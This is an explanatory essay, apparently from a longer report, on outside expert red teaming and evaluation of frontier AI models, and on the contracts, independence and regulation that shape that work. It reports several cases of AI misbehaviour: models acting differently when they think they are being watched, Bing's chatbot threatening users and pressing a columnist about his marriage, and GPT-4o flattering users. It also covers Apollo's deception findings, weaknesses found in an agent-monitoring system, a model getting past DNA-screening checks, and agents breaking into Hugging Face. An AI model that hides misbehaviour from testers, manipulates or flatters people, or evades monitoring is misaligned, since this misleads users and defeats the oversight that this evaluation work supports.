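In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on questions about biology and biosecurity, as earlier models had done on the virology test. Ahmad and colleagues predicted in 2024 that as models improved, people would need to know more to judge how dangerous an answer is, so fewer would be qualified to do it.

Suppose Heron makes 1,000 true-or-false claims about virology and gets 95% of them right. A virologist checks the claims from memory. She would get 85% of them right herself, and her mistakes are unrelated to Heron's. She will disagree with Heron on 185 claims and mark them all as errors, but Heron will be right about roughly 140 of them. Heron's score will therefore appear to be 81.5% instead of 95%. She will also accept seven or eight of Heron's 50 real errors because she holds the same false beliefs.

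A developer that relied on her marks would underestimate how accurate Heron's answers are. Letting her look things up would help, and several experts could discuss any of Heron's claims that they dispute. Where it is safe, checking results is better than relying on opinions. If Heron writes code to break into a test computer, the testers can run it and see whether it gets in. They can also test Heron's advice on a harmless laboratory procedure, although that takes far longer.

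Testers who know their own field but have little experience with AI can also underestimate a model. OpenAI found that domain experts struggled to get revealing results from the GPT-4 base model, which had not gone through post-training. The remedy is elicitation, which means working to bring out a model's full ability. To do this, the AI Security Institute rewrites prompts, trains models further on particular tasks and gives them software tools. It admits that it has a long way to go before it can claim to match what a determined attacker could achieve.

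Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers spend a week adjusting their prompts until Heron solves ten puzzles, its score on those ten will be inflated. The institute therefore uses different tasks for practice and for the final test.

Even skilled testers may miss risks if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, warned that evaluators are losing the ability to study models that don't believe anyone is watching them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. But he also finds it very difficult to apply test results to other settings. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that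 the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023 and began giving access to people on a waiting list. A week later Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked to it for about two hours. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and tried to persuade him that he was unhappy in his marriage. Other users published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them.

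Microsoft had red-teamed both the underlying model and the search product, and its staff had worked hard on the problem of wrong answers, an obvious worry for a search engine. The model was a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI's outside experts had been examining since the previous summer. But people usually ask a search engine a question or two and then leave. After the first week, Microsoft acknowledged that it had not fully envisioned people chatting with Bing for entertainment. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could adopt a tone the company had not intended.

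If a failure appears only after 15 questions, testers who stop at five will never see it, however many conversations they hold. The usual way of calculating the chance of finding a failure assumes that any conversation could fail, but here the short ones almost never did. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, which greatly reduced the problem but made the chatbot less useful, and it relaxed the limit within days.

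Microsoft might not have guessed that people would want to ask a search engine about its secret wishes, but it could have paid a few testers to keep talking to it for two hours. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that nobody could have discovered such problems in a laboratory, which seems only half right.

Microsoft also had some warning from users. It had been trying out a chatbot called Sydney in India, and in November 2022 someone complained on the company's support forum that the chatbot was rude and hostile. Microsoft later said that this version of Sydney was an older feature based on earlier models. The complaint therefore does not prove that the company knew how the new chatbot would behave, but it was a good reason to test for hostility in long conversations. A support forum is a poor place for such a report because its staff are used to routine problems,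 such as lost passwords, and may not know that a red team exists.

Most of the causes described above probably contributed. The testers looked for harms that experts already recognised in search engines, and they expected people to use the chatbot as a search engine. OpenAI's experts had examined a model without what Microsoft later built around it. The easiest remedy would have been to let some people use the chatbot for whatever they liked and for as long as they wanted, and to read the longest conversations first.

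### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, popularised the phrase "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. In 2024, Michael Feffer and four colleagues applied it to AI in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They found that organisations used the term "red teaming" for exercises with very different aims, methods and consequences. They argued that red teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a way to address every risk comes close to security theater.

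Developers reply that red teaming is one of several ways to identify risks. Ahmad and colleagues, citing Feffer's paper, say it is not a cure-all and list benchmarks, automated attacks and outside assessments as other tools. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, likewise describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's own. For example, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments to evaluate Astra's hacking ability.

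Layers are a good defence if they fail in different ways. Suppose that three kinds of test each miss 20% of risks and that their failures are independent. All three would miss only

0.2³ = 0.8%

of risks. But if one risk in ten is something nobody at the company or on its panels has thought of, no layer will look for it, and the share of missed risks rises to

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7%

Adding another layer of AI testing may catch few additional risks, because the layers often rely on the same threat model. That model can determine which experts a developer invites, what they try and which benchmarks the developer builds from their reports. Bing's chatbot went through several kinds of testing, and none prevented its long, hostile conversations.

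Red teamers have found real faults that developers then fixed, such as the visual synonyms that got past DALL-E 2's filters, so it is wrong to dismiss red teaming as only for show. But when a company announces that experts have red-teamed its model without saying what they tried, for how long, on which version and with what result, it may reassure the public without giving any evidence. Ahmad and colleagues nearly agree with this criticism, since they want red teaming to be combined with thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers.

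### What automated tests can take over

Automated tests are best at repeating and varying something a person has already found. Once a red teamer notices that Heron drops some refusals when a conversation changes language, a program can test all 1,560 (40 × 39) possible switches between 40 languages and repeat the test for each new version. A program can also keep a conversation going for hundreds of turns, so Microsoft could now easily check whether a chatbot becomes hostile after the fifteenth question.

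The AI Security Institute says expert red teaming usually covers fewer subjects than automated tests, and its experts usually try each scenario only once. So it makes sense to have automated tests search widely and experts examine the strangest results. Ahmad and colleagues hope this use of automation will save people time and spare them some of the disturbing material.

Somebody still has to decide what the program should look for and what counts as a bad answer. At the institute, experts write the marking guides that language models use to grade open-ended answers, and the institute adjusts the automatic grades to match human ones. The experts have to keep updating the guides, because if criminals invent a new scam, a program using last year's guide may keep giving Heron full marks for answers that help them carry it out.

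Judging whether an attack would be practical also takes someone who knows the field. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of the model without safeguards beat every earlier model on a test about DNA synthesis screening, the checks that sellers make to avoid supplying dangerous genetic material. The model found a way past some of those checks, but SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient for a malicious person to carry out. Judged by the score alone, the model would have seemed to pose a serious new danger.

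## How independent are outside experts, and do their findings change decisions?

An outside tester can find a serious fault in an unreleased model and still have no effect on its release. Her contract largely determines whether she is free to report the fault, and people at the company whom she may never meet decide whether to act on her report.

### What outsiders sign

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. It calls them illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

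The confidentiality clause covers whatever assessors learn about OpenAI's business and research, everything they produce for the company, and the terms of the contract. It also covers outputs from models that the public can't use. If Heron's developer used the same contract, a virologist who got a dangerous answer from an early version could not show the answer or her notes on it to anyone outside the company.

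Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research or teaching if they reveal nothing confidential and OpenAI approves the use in writing first. The contract treats unreleased snapshots as non-public models, so the launch of the finished model does not automatically allow assessors to discuss faults in earlier versions, which are often the ones they tested. Under one excerpt, however, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets.

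In 2019, OpenAI could block outside research groups' papers on GPT-2 only on safety grounds. The 2025 contract excerpts contain no such limit. OpenAI says in the accompanying post that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but a cautious assessor would want that written into the contract.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or credit for using its models, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results.

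OpenAI gave more detail in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The company said evaluators of its o3 model could publish freely about tests on the released version, but needed approval to publish results from before the release. System cards contain excerpts that both sides have agreed on, and sometimes OpenAI's own summary, which it shows to the evaluator first. OpenAI has the final say over what the cards include.

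OpenAI also told the institute that at least one evaluator had tested o3 for more than two weeks without interruption. Journalists had reported that testers got only days. Both accounts could be true, because the survey covered only the longest period any evaluator received.

xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it had, but declined to name the testers.

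### The case for these terms, and the case against

Developers can share far more with experts who have agreed to keep it confidential. Without such agreements, OpenAI would probably not have let outsiders read GPT-5's chain of thought or the records of its gpt-oss experiments. A developer's review before publication can also catch mistakes, such as a test in which one model had web access and the others did not. If developers didn't pay testers, only specialists with a salary from elsewhere could afford to spend weeks on a test.

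The main objection is that the developer chooses the expert, the question and what gets published. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about the choice of reviewer, since Anthropic and OpenAI select their own. A developer can get a comfortable result even from an honest reviewer by picking one whose speciality is something the model does badly.

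Outside experts' independence also depends on who chooses the questions they investigate. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed the invitation but pointed out that it excluded problems people had already reported. Outsiders could not tell which problems those were or whether OpenAI had fixed them. She also asks who decides what counts as evidence and how findings enter decisions, which offering a prize does not settle.

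Control over wording can mislead readers even if every assessor is competent and nobody alters a sentence. Suppose that five organisations test Heron for the same serious fault, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one reports no problem is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If a developer could choose which of the five reports to quote, it would usually have a reassuring one, even though on average four of them had found the fault. Listing every outside test in the system card, including those whose results the developer disputes, would largely solve this.

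Even when pay doesn't depend on this year's result, it may influence an assessor who hopes for another contract next year. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do without supervision, takes no money for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models through access and tokens. Refusing payment removes the financial motive, but METR still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could stop inviting it.

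### From a tester's report to a decision

Suppose that five days before Heron's launch, a red teamer reports that she got it to copy her voice in four calls out of ten. Heron should speak only in preset voices. The developer's staff try to repeat her result, then decide how serious it is. An engineer estimates that a proper fix will take three weeks. A committee hears a short summary and makes a recommendation, and an executive chooses between a delay, a quick filter and a launch on schedule.

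The finding can lose detail at every step. The summary may reduce "four calls in ten" to "some voice similarity", and the executive may never learn that the tester considered the finding a reason to wait. OpenAI's procedure for severe risks is similar. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Neither the contract excerpts nor the survey answers show that outside testers have a right to address either group.

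Developers act on many findings from outside experts. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's speech feature after testers heard it imitate them, and revised the gpt-oss experiment after outside reviewers criticised the method. In both cases, the outsiders had found a specific problem that engineers could fix.

Government testers have had similar success. In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a different kind of attack, and the combination succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says the collaboration improved security. However, the team seems to have found these flaws after the product's release.

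Findings are harder for a developer to act on when they question the release itself. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to use it, even internally. Anthropic published that advice in the system card. It attributed much of the problem to a gap in the training, and released a later version after correcting that gap. This is probably as much as an outside assessor can expect to achieve under the usual terms. However, Anthropic had time to change the model, so it did not have to choose between following the advice and launching.

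### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced that choice with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. After the update's release on 25 April 2025, users soon complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering them whatever they said. OpenAI was also concerned that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

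OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so nobody could say whether the testers had noticed something important or merely disliked a change of tone. OpenAI launched the new version based on the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

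The testers appear to have been OpenAI's own experts, since the company says internal staff do such checks. That makes the case more worrying for outsiders, because colleagues with direct access to the decision-makers did not persuade them, and an external tester with a feedback form would presumably have found it harder.

The decision was less careless than it now looks. Testers often dislike something about a new model, and a company cannot delay every launch because someone feels uneasy. OpenAI's mistake was to discount the concern because it had not been measured. It could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them and shown these to people who had not seen the model. Within a day or two, this might have turned "slightly off" into a complaint that anyone could test, such as "it agrees with me when I am wrong".

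OpenAI promised afterwards to treat personality and reliability problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an opt-in early trial phase for users. These reforms are sensible, but their value depends on what OpenAI does when a few testers have concerns about a model with excellent metrics.

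### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 test group

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, has described the same problem from a tester's point of view. His company was an OpenAI customer, and in 2022 he got early access to GPT-4, tested it intensively for about two months and joined the red team. He told the story publicly in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned.

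According to Labenz, the early version of GPT-4 would answer almost any request, however harmful, and a version with added safeguards was still easy to get round. He found the red team small and poorly guided, and thought many members contributed little. He worried that OpenAI did not understand how powerful the model was. After consulting a few people he knew, he took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration but had not tried the model. Soon afterwards OpenAI removed Labenz from the programme, saying he had discussed GPT-4 with outsiders.

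This account is Labenz's own recollection. He admits that he talked to people outside the group, and a company has good reason to exclude a tester who breaks confidentiality. He became more positive after the release, when he saw that OpenAI had done more safety work than he had known about. This suggests that his original alarm came partly from how little OpenAI told its testers.

A tester who believes that staff are ignoring a danger needs someone else to report it to. If testers can only tell the staff member who has already disagreed or a friend outside the company, some will tell the friend. A developer could make this less likely by giving testers a named contact on the board's safety committee and by telling them, before the programme ends, what it has done with their reports.

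### Moving assessors into the building

On 12 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. He spoke of giving evaluators desks, badges, laptops and a right to publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Ten days later OpenAI announced that outsiders could assess models during training, but it named no partners and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work.

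The first assessor Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also a major customer, with the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. These financial ties make it hard to call Accenture independent. Anthropic wrote that the money for evaluation should come from governments or a shared fund, but neither source of funding exists yet.

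Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks much stronger than those with its other partners. Reuters reports that in October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, except to customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require certain narrowly defined redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers of partners, where evaluators have a narrow task and need approval to publish.

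In a small pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not say independently what OpenAI had redacted. Access on this scale clearly helps people find problems, but the researchers had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had repaired the weaknesses in its working safeguards.

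OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms and the reactions to them.

| Organisation | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
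| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour | The first assessment lasts six weeks, and results about internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

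Apollo's terms include some protections. Six of its people will work on the assessment for four months, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for redactions because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Critics replied that this was far from employee-level access. For example, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee with a complaint about her managers probably won't want them to know before she makes it. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally.

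thezvi's most important criticism is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI had asked for this in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's list of priorities began with safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages a risk adequately. One question for assessors was whether staff had kept to the conditions in those arguments. Studying a model is useful, but most of the failures in this section happened after somebody had studied it.

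### Talking to outsiders

The rules on employees' contact with outsiders became more sensitive after OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, in early October. Two of them had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

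OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns. It has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. Employees who can't tell which disclosures would break the rules will probably say less. OpenAI could help by giving staff a written list of what they may tell embedded assessors, and by letting them talk in private, as METR has proposed.

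### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed people about how they used its models, but METR thought the sample, wording and answer options made the survey weak evidence about risk.

In November METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, based on staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's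 July models was low, but suggested that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing these findings, although they are uncomfortable for a company preparing to sell its shares to the public. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

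Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He also said that this study began before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it.

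His argument is reasonable for a recipe that makes research faster, but it is also very convenient, because almost any evidence of rapid progress will be commercially sensitive. The redactions matter more here than usual because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second assessor could read the unredacted version and state whether it agrees with METR's conclusion, so that the public would not have to rely on METR alone and no secrets would be disclosed.

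Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR was able to state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that apart from what the report noted, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

### What the rules require

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and even the binding rules leave developers a lot of choice about outsiders.

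| Rule or promise | Is it binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, but not necessarily by outsiders |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers choose whether to sign; following it is one way to comply with the Act | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Disclosure of how the developer uses outside assessors |
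| Testing agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | No | Access for government experts |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | No | Independent assessment of safety controls |

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has the most detailed requirements. Its chapter on safety and security lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information about a risk. It also commits developers to having qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. Developers are also excused if they search early and can't find anyone suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can do this work, but a developer that offered poor terms might easily qualify for it.

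The Code says that evaluators need adequate access without settling exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make the term more precise:

- **AL1:** evaluators can question the model and receive minimal information about it.
- **AL2:** they can also see or change some of its inner workings, and receive substantial information.
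- **AL3:** they have full access to the model, including its weights, and comprehensive information.

With these labels, a system card could convey in three characters what now takes a paragraph, and readers could give less weight to a reassuring AL1 result. The levels differ from Anthropic's three tiers, which also determine what an evaluator may publish. For example, an assessor could have AL3 access to Heron but no right to tell anyone about it, while a hobbyist using the public version could publish anything.

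California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The act also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but this protection would not normally cover outside testers.

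Government testers have advantages over private assessors, including classified knowledge about weapons and no need for the developer's money. But their agreements with OpenAI are voluntary, and they cannot stop a launch if they find a problem. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord has no legal force, so the main penalty for breaking it is public embarrassment.

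Developers' written commitments are weakest on finding unknown risks, where outside experts could help most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers' safety policies against a long list of criteria, including open-ended third-party red teaming to find new kinds of risk. No developer earned as much as half the available marks overall, and hardly any had a systematic way of looking for unknown risks. A company may do more than its policy promises, as OpenAI's open-ended campaigns show. But if a practice isn't in the policy, the company can skip it before a rushed launch without breaking a promise, and the outside experts it doesn't invite have no chance to object.
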